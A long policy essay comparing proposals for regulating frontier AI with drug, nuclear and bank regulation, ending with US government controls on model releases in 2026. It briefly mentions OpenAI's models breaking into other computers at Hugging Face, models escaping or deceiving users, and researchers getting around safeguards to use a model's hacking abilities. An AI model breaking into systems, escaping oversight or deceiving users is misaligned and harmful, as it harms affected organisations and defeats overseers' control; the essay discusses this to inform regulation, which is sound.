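Copying the FDA's rules directly would be too strict in one respect. A device manufacturer that departs from its plan is usually breaking the law. Under the same rule, an AI developer that discovered a new attack could not block it until it had finished its tests. Developers should be free to tighten a safeguard or switch off a feature immediately and report the change afterwards. These changes could inconvenience legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers whose questions a stricter filter blocks, but the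 developer can reverse them.

Some technical maintenance would also qualify. The FDA lets device plans include new operating systems and updated cloud infrastructure. A developer might similarly move a model to different chips or compress it to make it cheaper to run, if repeated tests showed that its abilities and refusals stayed within set limits. Small edits to the model's standing instructions might qualify on the same condition.

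A plan should not cover retraining meant to make the model more capable, new tools that let it act on other computers, weaker safeguards or the release of weights. It might therefore cover most of a developer's changes but few of the ones that worry regulators most. It would still be useful, because it would leave the regulator's staff more time for the dangerous changes.

Such a plan would have no use under most of the current proposals. A PCCP excuses a company from asking permission again, so it makes sense only where the company needed permission in the first place. The FDA accepts a plan only in types of submission on which it makes an affirmative decision. The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require approval for a model.

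OpenAI's proposal comes closer. During the first evaluation, CAISI and a developer could agree on which later updates would not need another evaluation, which would supply the missing thresholds. But CAISI would have no power to block a release, so it could not stop an update that broke the agreement. Under *Certified Safe*, the agency can suspend a certificate, so a developer that broke its plan could lose the right to offer the model at all.

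## Licences before training on the model of nuclear regulation

Three proposals from 2024 would apply the nuclear practice of licensing before construction to frontier AI, and require a licence before a large training run. They come from the Center for AI Policy, the campaign group ControlAI, and Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND. *Certified Safe* and the 2023 blueprint would also require approval before training, but the three 2024 proposals would license the data centre as well.

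### How a reactor gets its licence

The older American route has two steps, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company first applies to the NRC for a construction permit, with a preliminary design and an analysis of the site and of possible accidents. NRC staff review the application, and an independent committee of reactor experts advises on it. A board of one lawyer and two technical experts must then hold a public hearing. The permit only allows the company to build the plant. To run it, the company must submit the final design and its emergency procedures for a second review. According to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, 98 per cent of operating American plants took this route.

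The drawback is that a company could spend billions on a plant and then fail to get its operating licence. According to NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, this worry led the NRC to create a combined licence, which has been available since 1989. The company submits a nearly complete design at the start. Its licence lists the inspections and tests it must carry out during construction and the acceptance criteria for each. The commission allows the plant to start only after verifying that it meets those criteria. Opponents can get a hearing at that stage only if they show that the plant has missed or will miss a criterion. Under both routes, inspectors stay on site once the plant is running.

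Southern Company applied in March 2008 for a combined licence for two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, and received it in February 2012. The reactors entered commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, at a total cost of about $35 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion. The licence review took four of the sixteen years between the application and the second reactor's entry into operation. Construction took most of the rest, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction.

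President Trump nevertheless blamed the NRC for the shortage of new plants. In his executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he wrote that 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but that only two of those authorised since were in commercial operation. The comparison is rather unfair to the commission, because electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1970s and construction costs rose. The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, and enforces this limit by capping the hourly fees that the commission can collect.

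The order also told the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months. The first major change to its reactor rules came in October 2026, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). Applicants may now rely on test data from government demonstration reactors if they identify how the commercial plant differs. In November the commission announced that its independent experts would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). An AI regulator would save little time by focusing expert review this way, since almost every frontier model is novel in some way that matters.

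### The Responsible AI Act

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy announced a model bill for Congress, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The bill divides AI systems into four tiers and would create an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head would need Senate confirmation. The blogger thezvi went through the bill's text section by section in *RTFB*.

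| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those trained with fewer than 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At first, those at or above 10^24 that fit no higher tier | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop training if the system scores 80 per cent on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with abilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
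| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency writes within 30 months |

Under the bill, a high-concern system would need four permits: for the hardware, for training, for possessing the weights and for deployment. Each would be narrow. A training permit, for example, would cover one system, and the developer would need another to add unlisted features. The permit to possess weights is the closest to nuclear regulation, because American law also requires a licence to hold enriched uranium or plutonium. It would presumably outlaw keeping a copy of a leaked model.

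To get a training permit, the developer would describe the most capable system it intended to build and explain why that would be safe. It would need a theory of how the system's abilities would develop during training, and a plan for what to do if the theory turned out wrong, including a complete halt. The application would also cover the computing budget and the measures to stop the model from escaping. Three randomly chosen officials would decide within 60 days. The developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

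The agency would score each application, partly on the developer's reputation. thezvi liked many of the criteria but wanted more of them to be fixed requirements, because a developer could spend heavily on a model without knowing what score it would need for release. Much the same risk led the NRC to offer combined licences. He also objected that the appeals process gave companies several chances to overturn a refusal, because he thought wrongly approving a dangerous model would be a worse mistake than wrongly refusing a safe one.

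The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During an emergency the government could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or stop frontier development. If a developer trained a model after being refused a permit, those responsible would risk 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit would be a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. The lighter penalty might give a company that expected a refusal a reason not to apply.

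Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the bill an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", the legal term for censorship before publication. thezvi thought the draft was serious and thoughtful but its threshold of 10^24 too low. By the estimates given earlier, Kimi K2.5 would have been above that threshold and so at least of medium concern.

The next version, announced by the Center for AI Policy (2025), is milder. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and requires an independent audit before a deployment permit is issued. Before a model is released, the proposal relies mainly on minimum security standards for data centres.

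### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI has a more drastic aim. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, while countries set up international controls and scientists learn how to keep such systems under human control. For legislators, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

- A compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that operate above 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
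- A training licence for any run above 10^25 operations. The developer would submit a plan for managing the risks, with procedures for shutting the system down.
- An application licence for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the product added no significant capability.

The compute threshold is very low. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, and that many would take more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations. Romney's Senate bill set its reporting threshold for data centres a thousand times higher. A low threshold makes it harder to split a large training run among many small sites, but it would also cover universities and ordinary companies that could never train a frontier model on their own machines.

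ControlAI would ban some AI systems outright instead of licensing them, even below the thresholds. The ban would cover AI that surpasses people at general tasks, breaks out of its environment or improves other AI systems. In a version of the brief written for ControlAI's campaigns in other countries, the regulator could also revoke licences, delete systems and prosecute offenders. A ban on superintelligence resembles the treaties against nuclear weapons more than it resembles nuclear power regulation, because the NRC licenses reactors so that companies can build them safely.

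When ControlAI posted its plan, *A Narrow Path*, online, readers objected to its ban on AI that improves AI. One thought the ban would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the ban covered only systems "found" by mathematical optimisation, not software that people write. Another reader pointed out that such systems include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

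### A licence for each stage

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, specifies less of the design. He divides the work into three stages (assembling the hardware, training and deployment) and argues that a regime needs requirements at each stage. He uses the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI at the time as an example, and suggests that Microsoft could hold a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would then need a development licence to train a model in one of them and a deployment licence to offer it to customers.

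| Stage | Responsible AI Act (2024) | ControlAI | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Permit for a particular collection of hardware | Licence above 10^17 operations per second | Licence that depends on security |
| Training | Permit for each high-concern system | Licence above 10^25 operations | Licence, with tests at regular intervals during training |
| Holding the weights | Separate permit | No separate licence | Access controls and checks on insiders |
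| Release | Permit for one version and one set of users | Part of the risk plan for the training licence | Licence that depends on test results |
| After release | New permit for a substantial change | Application licence for products and modified models | Continued testing, with monitoring of what goes in and comes out |

Smith also considers a single licence granted before development starts, with conditions that last until deployment. Another option is to license only deployment but refuse the licence if the developer trained the model carelessly. That would be simpler to run, and the threat of refusal might make a developer careful from the start. But it would do nothing about a developer that never applied, and refusing a licence could not undo the theft of a model.

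### Why a review before release can come too late

The strongest argument for requiring a licence before training is that a release review happens only after the model exists. Smith gives the example of another country stealing a frontier model from a data centre with poor security. That country could use the model without any release review. A model stolen during training may also be more dangerous than the released version, because developers usually leave much of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests until near the end.

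A developer can also get ahead of the regulator by deploying a new model internally, on its own software and research, as soon as training ends. If the model sabotages that work or breaks into other computers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, a check at release would come too late to prevent it.

Requiring approval only at release could even make internal deployment more attractive. A company that doubts its best model would pass could keep it in-house, use it to write software or design drugs, and sell the results. The public would then face some of the model's risks even though no outsider had tested it.

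These arguments justify oversight before release, but not all of them justify requiring a licence before training. The risk of theft does, because security has to be in place before there is a model to steal. Internal use is better reviewed after training ends and before employees start using the model, because testers then have a model to examine. A law can also cover the period before release without requiring a licence. The House bill described earlier, *The FRONTIER Act*, counts the development, storage, use and deployment of a model as possible sources of catastrophic risk.

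### What a regulator can know before training

Reactor engineers can estimate the danger of a plant before it is built, because they know its design and have records of how such parts fail. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in a million attempts. But engineers know that a flood or a maintenance error can disable both at once. If 5 per cent of failures have such a shared cause, the chance of losing both pumps rises to about 1 in 20,000. The regulator can then require a third pump of a different make, or require that one pump be placed on higher ground.

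An AI developer can't do this calculation before training, because it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do and has no failure rates to look up. Even after training, a developer that relies on both the model's refusals and a separate filter can't safely multiply their failure rates. An attacker will look for wording that gets past both, so when both fail, they will usually have a shared cause.

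*A Narrow Path* acknowledges in its introduction that nobody can currently predict in advance how intelligent an advanced AI will be. This complicates its plan to ban AI above a certain level of intelligence, because an official reviewing an application for a training licence could not tell whether the run would exceed that level. The decision would have to rest mainly on the amount of computation, which is an increasingly poor guide to intelligence.

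A combined licence would suit developers because they would know before training which tests the finished model had to pass. But it would require the regulator to list every important test in advance, one of the problems *Certified Safe* could not solve. The NRC can certify a standard reactor design for 15 years and let several companies build it. Frontier developers rarely train the same model twice, so there would be much less experience to draw on for each application.

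Checks during training are more promising. Under AI-FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, developers would train larger models in steps, submit saved versions to outside testers and log them with the national regulator. Operators start a new reactor in a similar way, by raising its power gradually and testing it at each level. Checks during training would let the regulator find out that a forecast in the licence application was wrong while the developer could still stop, though they would not make the application more accurate. Pausing for tests would be expensive, because thousands of chips might stand idle.

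For now, a training licence would be mainly a judgement about the company, as anticipated in the 2023 blueprint. That may be enough to justify one, but the licence would not be evidence that the model will be safe.

### Counting chips, and an IAEA for AI

Nuclear controls also depend on materials that are hard to make and can be measured. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Its inspectors compare what a country has declared with what they find.

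AI chips are less suitable than plutonium as a target for regulation, because companies buy them in huge numbers for ordinary business and no fixed amount makes a dangerous model. A developer can also make do with fewer chips by running them for longer. One reader who replied to ControlAI's plan thought its main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does not stop algorithms from improving. Chips also matter much less after training, because running a finished model takes so few of them.

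Governments could still monitor the largest training runs by tracking chips, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is difficult to hide. With compute licences, a government could therefore identify who is able to train a frontier model, but not who already has a copy of one.

In the Financial Times in 2026, Sam Altman called for an international body modelled on the IAEA. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a forum led by the United States would certify countries, companies and safety standards under his proposal, and those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. The IAEA is best known for checking that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It does not certify countries or companies, and national regulators license reactors.

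Altman's forum would therefore have a broader job than the IAEA. To certify a company, it would have to judge security and safety practices, for which there is no measurement equivalent to weighing plutonium. Access to American models is an incentive for countries that have none, but it would have less effect on China, which has strong models already.

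## Examining the developer on the model of bank supervision

A training licence would depend mainly on a judgement about the company, and bank regulators routinely make that kind of judgement. Peter Wills, the advocacy group ARI and two writers for the Carnegie Endowment have all drawn on bank regulation in their proposals for regulating AI developers.

### Examinations, ratings and capital

To get a charter, the founders of a bank must show the regulator a credible business plan, enough money and suitable managers. Most banks go through this approval only once.

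Examinations then continue for as long as the bank exists. At banks with more than $100 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team that meets managers, reads internal risk reports and examines particular subjects closely, such as cybersecurity. Some examinations cover the same subject at several banks so examiners can compare them. When examiners find a fault, they issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The finding stays open until they are satisfied the bank has fixed the fault.

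Examiners also rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They can give more weight to whichever weakness matters most when they set the overall rating, because it is not an average. Ratings are confidential, partly because a bad one could cause a run on the bank.

Bank supervision is mostly a matter of judgement. Conti-Brown and Vanatta's *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* describes a long-standing tension between discretion and bright-line rules. Congress added some such rules in 1991, after regulators had let many failing savings institutions stay open too long. Under these rules, called prompt corrective action, a bank faces stricter measures as its capital falls.

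Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Three of the ratios compare capital with the bank's assets weighted by risk, so that an ordinary business loan counts for more than a government bond. They differ in what they accept as capital. Common equity is the strictest, tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital also includes some long-term debt. The leverage ratio ignores the risk weights. The eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, from the online edition of federal rules, gives these levels for national banks:

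| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

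A bank must meet every required ratio to be in one of the top two categories. A bank with $9 billion in total capital and $100 billion in risk-weighted assets is adequately capitalised by the ratio of the two. If it loses $1.5 billion, that ratio falls to about 7.5 per cent and the bank becomes undercapitalised, even if it still meets the other ratios.

An undercapitalised bank must give its regulator a plan for restoring its capital, and it can grow only within limits. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024), a manual chapter from the agency that insures bank deposits, separates the steps examiners must take from those they may choose. If a bank becomes critically undercapitalised, regulators normally have 90 days to take it over.

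### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put most of the new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed the bank that morning.

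The Federal Reserve had been examining the bank for years. In its own review, released that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) reported that the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Twelve were marked for immediate attention, and the oldest dated from June 2019. Only one was about how the bank modelled interest rate risk. Examiners issued it in November 2022, after noticing weaknesses in this area in 2020 and 2021 and offering only advice.

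The examiners were slow to act on the faults they did find. According to the Federal Reserve, they rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 through 2021 despite repeatedly recording weak risk management, and did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, but the bank failed before they delivered it or finished lowering its rating for market risk.

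The capital ratios did not force anyone to act either. The rules let the bank leave the unrealised losses on its securities out of its ratios, so it counted as well capitalised until the run. When the bank exceeded its internal limit for long-term interest rate risk in 2022, managers changed the assumptions in their risk model instead of reducing the risk. An AI developer that wanted to release a model could treat an inconvenient safety test in much the same way.

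People have drawn opposite lessons from the failure. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, partly blamed a move towards lighter supervision after a 2018 law. Staff told the review that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff also shrank by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while bank assets grew by 37 per cent. But a witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had been acting like management consultants and should concentrate on core financial risks. The findings give this view some support, since 20 of the 31 were about governance and controls, and many of those concerned computer systems.

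Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned a new, independent review. In June 2026, Campbell reported doubts about its neutrality in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Its initial findings, which Bowman announced in September, nevertheless agree with Barr's on the main point. Supervisors had known about the bank's major vulnerabilities for at least nine months before it failed and had not acted appropriately, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). An AI regulator that copied bank supervision would get good access to information, but it would need some other way to make sure its examiners acted on it in time.

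### Wills and the case for discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills traces supervision to banking and defines it as wide powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. An AI supervisor could read a developer's internal documents, observe its meetings and request more information about anything that worried it. At first it might mostly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If it found serious risks, it could delay a release, order changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

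The law would ban certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, for any developer that does not submit to supervision. Developers would therefore need approval, but as Wills describes it, they would get it by accepting oversight, whereas the founders of a bank must also persuade the regulator that the bank will be sound. Developers would not need approval for each release, although the power to delay one could have much the same effect.

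In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision is justified only if it can achieve the regulator's aim, no other kind of regulation can, and the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions, because fixed rules would soon be out of date and many of the worst dangers are still too uncertain to justify strict rules now.

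*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a LessWrong essay that builds on his work, suggests that examiners might want logs of a model's written reasoning and access to versions that developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. It argues that examiners would also need to know what a developer was doing between product releases, because examinations timed to those releases would miss the risks of internal deployment.

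### Coverage by spending

Wills suggests compute as one way to decide which companies to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer company spending. Their sample text uses an illustrative threshold of $1 billion, covering any developer that spent more than that on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

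They argue, in part, that training compute is hard to count. It is unclear whether to include the computation used when one model writes training data for another, or how to count a training run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point. A legislature could settle both questions, but states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

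A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would avoid the counting problem but would discourage developers from looking for those capabilities. Regulating how people use AI would not help with a model that deceives its users, because they would have little ability to detect the deception. Regulating use could also burden many more businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a 2025 Texas bill might have required a small firm to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

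Some risks don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage a company's security systems. A developer might also have one model that is very good at carrying out long tasks but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker one that has it. Neither might be alarming alone, but someone who used them together could do far more harm.

Proponents of bank-style supervision think an AI service used by hundreds of millions of people is more like a bank than a drug, because its safety depends on continuous work by the company that runs it. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

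Supervising the company also makes it less important to define what counts as a substantial modification. A developer could report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. It could report separately on any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether the decision produces a new model or changes an old one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on requiring prior approval. They say a spending threshold could trigger anything from disclosure to licences and inspections like those for nuclear plants. They propose whom to regulate, but a legislature would still have to decide what to require.

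One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that banking law already has tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large firms. They admit that they have no "very good answer" to dangerous models from companies that spend too little to be covered, and suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. This gap is serious if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but less so if the aim is to learn about them early.

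### ARI's standing examiners

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, has the most detailed design for examinations. The examinations would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Developers must meet both conditions, so one that trained its models efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold would be exempt, however much it spent. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities.

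Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- models acting autonomously, including loss of control

For each area, the framework would explain how the developer tests its models, which results would require a response and when the developer would notify the government. The regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle, but no revision could lower the margin of safety. This would deal with ARI's complaint that the state laws let a company comply with a weak framework.

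ARI would create an oversight team "modeled after the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banking institutions" to examine developers' safety practices, while other government teams tested the models. The testers might find that a model had reached a danger threshold and the developer had done nothing about it, and the examiners might find that the developer had never run its own tests.

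At first the government would do all of this work. Where enough private verifiers had qualified for government accreditation, each developer would choose one to examine it alongside the government. Later, two verifiers would do most of the examining in each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. The verifiers would check only whether a developer was following its framework, and government examiners would always judge whether the framework was good enough. Unlike FINRA, the verifiers could not write rules. ARI's plan would pay them through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of their income could come from any one developer. The plan would still work if no market for verifiers developed, unlike the House's FRONTIER Act.

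Developers would also file a confidential report every quarter on how far they had automated their AI research, including the share of computation used for autonomous work and the share of results that people checked. They would have four business days to report a material change. ARI took this idea from the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. ARI worries that automated research could advance faster than the regulator can revise its standards, and that human oversight will decline as the need for it grows.

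In an emergency, senior officials could order a developer to stop developing, using or releasing a model, or to recall one. The order would take effect immediately but would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force for a limited period while the court decided. To uphold it, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

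ARI would not require a developer to get permission before every release, but the developer would have to halt further development or deployment during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, which is close to requiring approval. The blueprint does not specify who could start such a dispute or how long it could last. If an examiner could start one, doubts about a safeguard might hold up a release for months on less evidence than a court would require for an emergency order. Congress would need to set a time limit on these disputes.

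### Where AI differs from banking

Bank examiners can point to a capital ratio when a bank resists them, and Congress can require them to act when the ratio falls too low. AI has no equivalent number. Capability tests show some of what a model can do, but there is no agreed way to combine their scores with the strength of the model's safeguards into a measure of danger.

The LessWrong essay replies that this is a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. That is reasonable, but the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank was flexible and still failed. ARI offers a partial substitute, because its frameworks would have to state in advance which test results require a response. But these thresholds would differ between companies, and a developer that designs its own tests has some control over whether it reaches them.

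A regulator could also tie automatic consequences to its findings instead of to a measure of danger. Banking already has a discretionary version of this. If a national bank has not corrected a poor rating for management or liquidity, for example, its regulator may treat it as if it were one capital category lower, though not as critically undercapitalised. An AI law could make the consequence compulsory, so that a developer with a serious security finding still open after 90 days could not start a larger training run. But examiners might hesitate to call a finding serious if they knew it could block a training run.

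Examiners would also be hard to find, because AI companies pay far more than the government and few people understand how the newest models work. Wills thinks that public service and real decision-making power would attract some of these people. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. The small number of companies would make staffing easier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and the LessWrong essay counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier. The same staffing would require between 45 and 120 examiners, which seems achievable. But Silicon Valley Bank had a team of about 20 when it failed, so a full team does not guarantee effective supervision.

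Examiners who spend years with one company may also come to share its point of view, and confidentiality makes this hard for outsiders to notice. Wills lists remedies from existing regimes, such as moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, barring them for several years from working for a company they supervised, and examining several companies on the same question. Rotation has a greater drawback in AI, where it might remove one of the few officials who understood a developer's systems.

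The most important difference between supervising banks and supervising AI developers is how much of the harm can be repaired when supervision fails. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the FDIC took it over, the government protected all of its depositors, and another bank bought most of the business within three weeks. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) examined why the failure caused a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. Still, money could repair most of the damage to customers. If thieves copy a model's parameters, or someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, the government cannot undo the harm by taking over the developer.

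Supporters of supervision can reply that examiners would see a dangerous model before its release, while the developer could still contain it. Wills expects examiners to learn of new capabilities that a company has not announced, and ARI's emergency orders would cover internal use. This is an advantage over waiting for a release review, but it depends on officials acting quickly. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had spent more than seven months on a document before customers brought the bank down in about two days.

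Requiring developers to get approval before taking irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, would be safer than relying on an examiner to intervene. Bank regulators also require prior approval for major decisions such as mergers, rather than relying on examinations alone.

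## How the US government came to control model releases in 2026

Nearly all the proposals described so far would need new legislation. In June 2026, the US government controlled the release of two companies' newest models without any new laws, by sending an export control letter to Anthropic and making a request to OpenAI. It did both within four weeks of an executive order that described government review of frontier models as voluntary.

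### The abandoned May plan

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and officials began to discuss whether to vet such models before release. In May, the director of President Trump's National Economic Council talked about an order that would treat models much as the FDA treats drugs. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, he disliked parts of the order and worried that it would "get in the way" of the American lead over China. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, and other technology figures had reportedly called him before he postponed the signing (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

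Accounts of the rejected draft differ. The Next Web described a mandatory 90-day review and formal authority for the government to evaluate models. But *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences between the draft and the order Trump later signed. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access instead of 30, and did not require officials to consult the Secretary of Commerce. If BGR is right, officials had already dropped the mandatory review by 21 May. Even a mandatory review would have been weaker than drug approval unless the government could also block a model's release.

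### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how well a model must score on the test to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether an unreleased model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

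Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports often described them as a period before public release.

The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is weaker than a ban on licensing. Agencies cannot claim that the order gave them such a power, but another clause preserves whatever powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

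### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it would need an export licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

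An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. According to a Reuters report summarised in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Outsiders couldn't judge who was right, because the government had published neither the letter nor its technical findings.

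Commerce often sends private letters of this kind, mostly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's lawyers found its legal basis novel in several ways:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
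- The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
- The rule on military intelligence that Lutnick cited concerns particular countries, but his letter covered all foreigners.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Lutnick meanwhile relaxed the controls. On 26 June he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners that wanted Mythos 5, but not users of Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

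### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were unavailable. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

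OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout, and on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It sent names to the government, which gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The framework the executive order had called for did not exist yet, so there was no agreed procedure.

OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), reported that the strongest version of the model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. By OpenAI's own standards, the model was therefore below the "critical" level of cyber risk. The company added that this sort of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

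CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the company had a "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official objected to the phrase, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This was formally true, since no order bound OpenAI. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's two best models off the market, so it would have needed a very good reason to refuse the government.

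### A secret framework and a public accord

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

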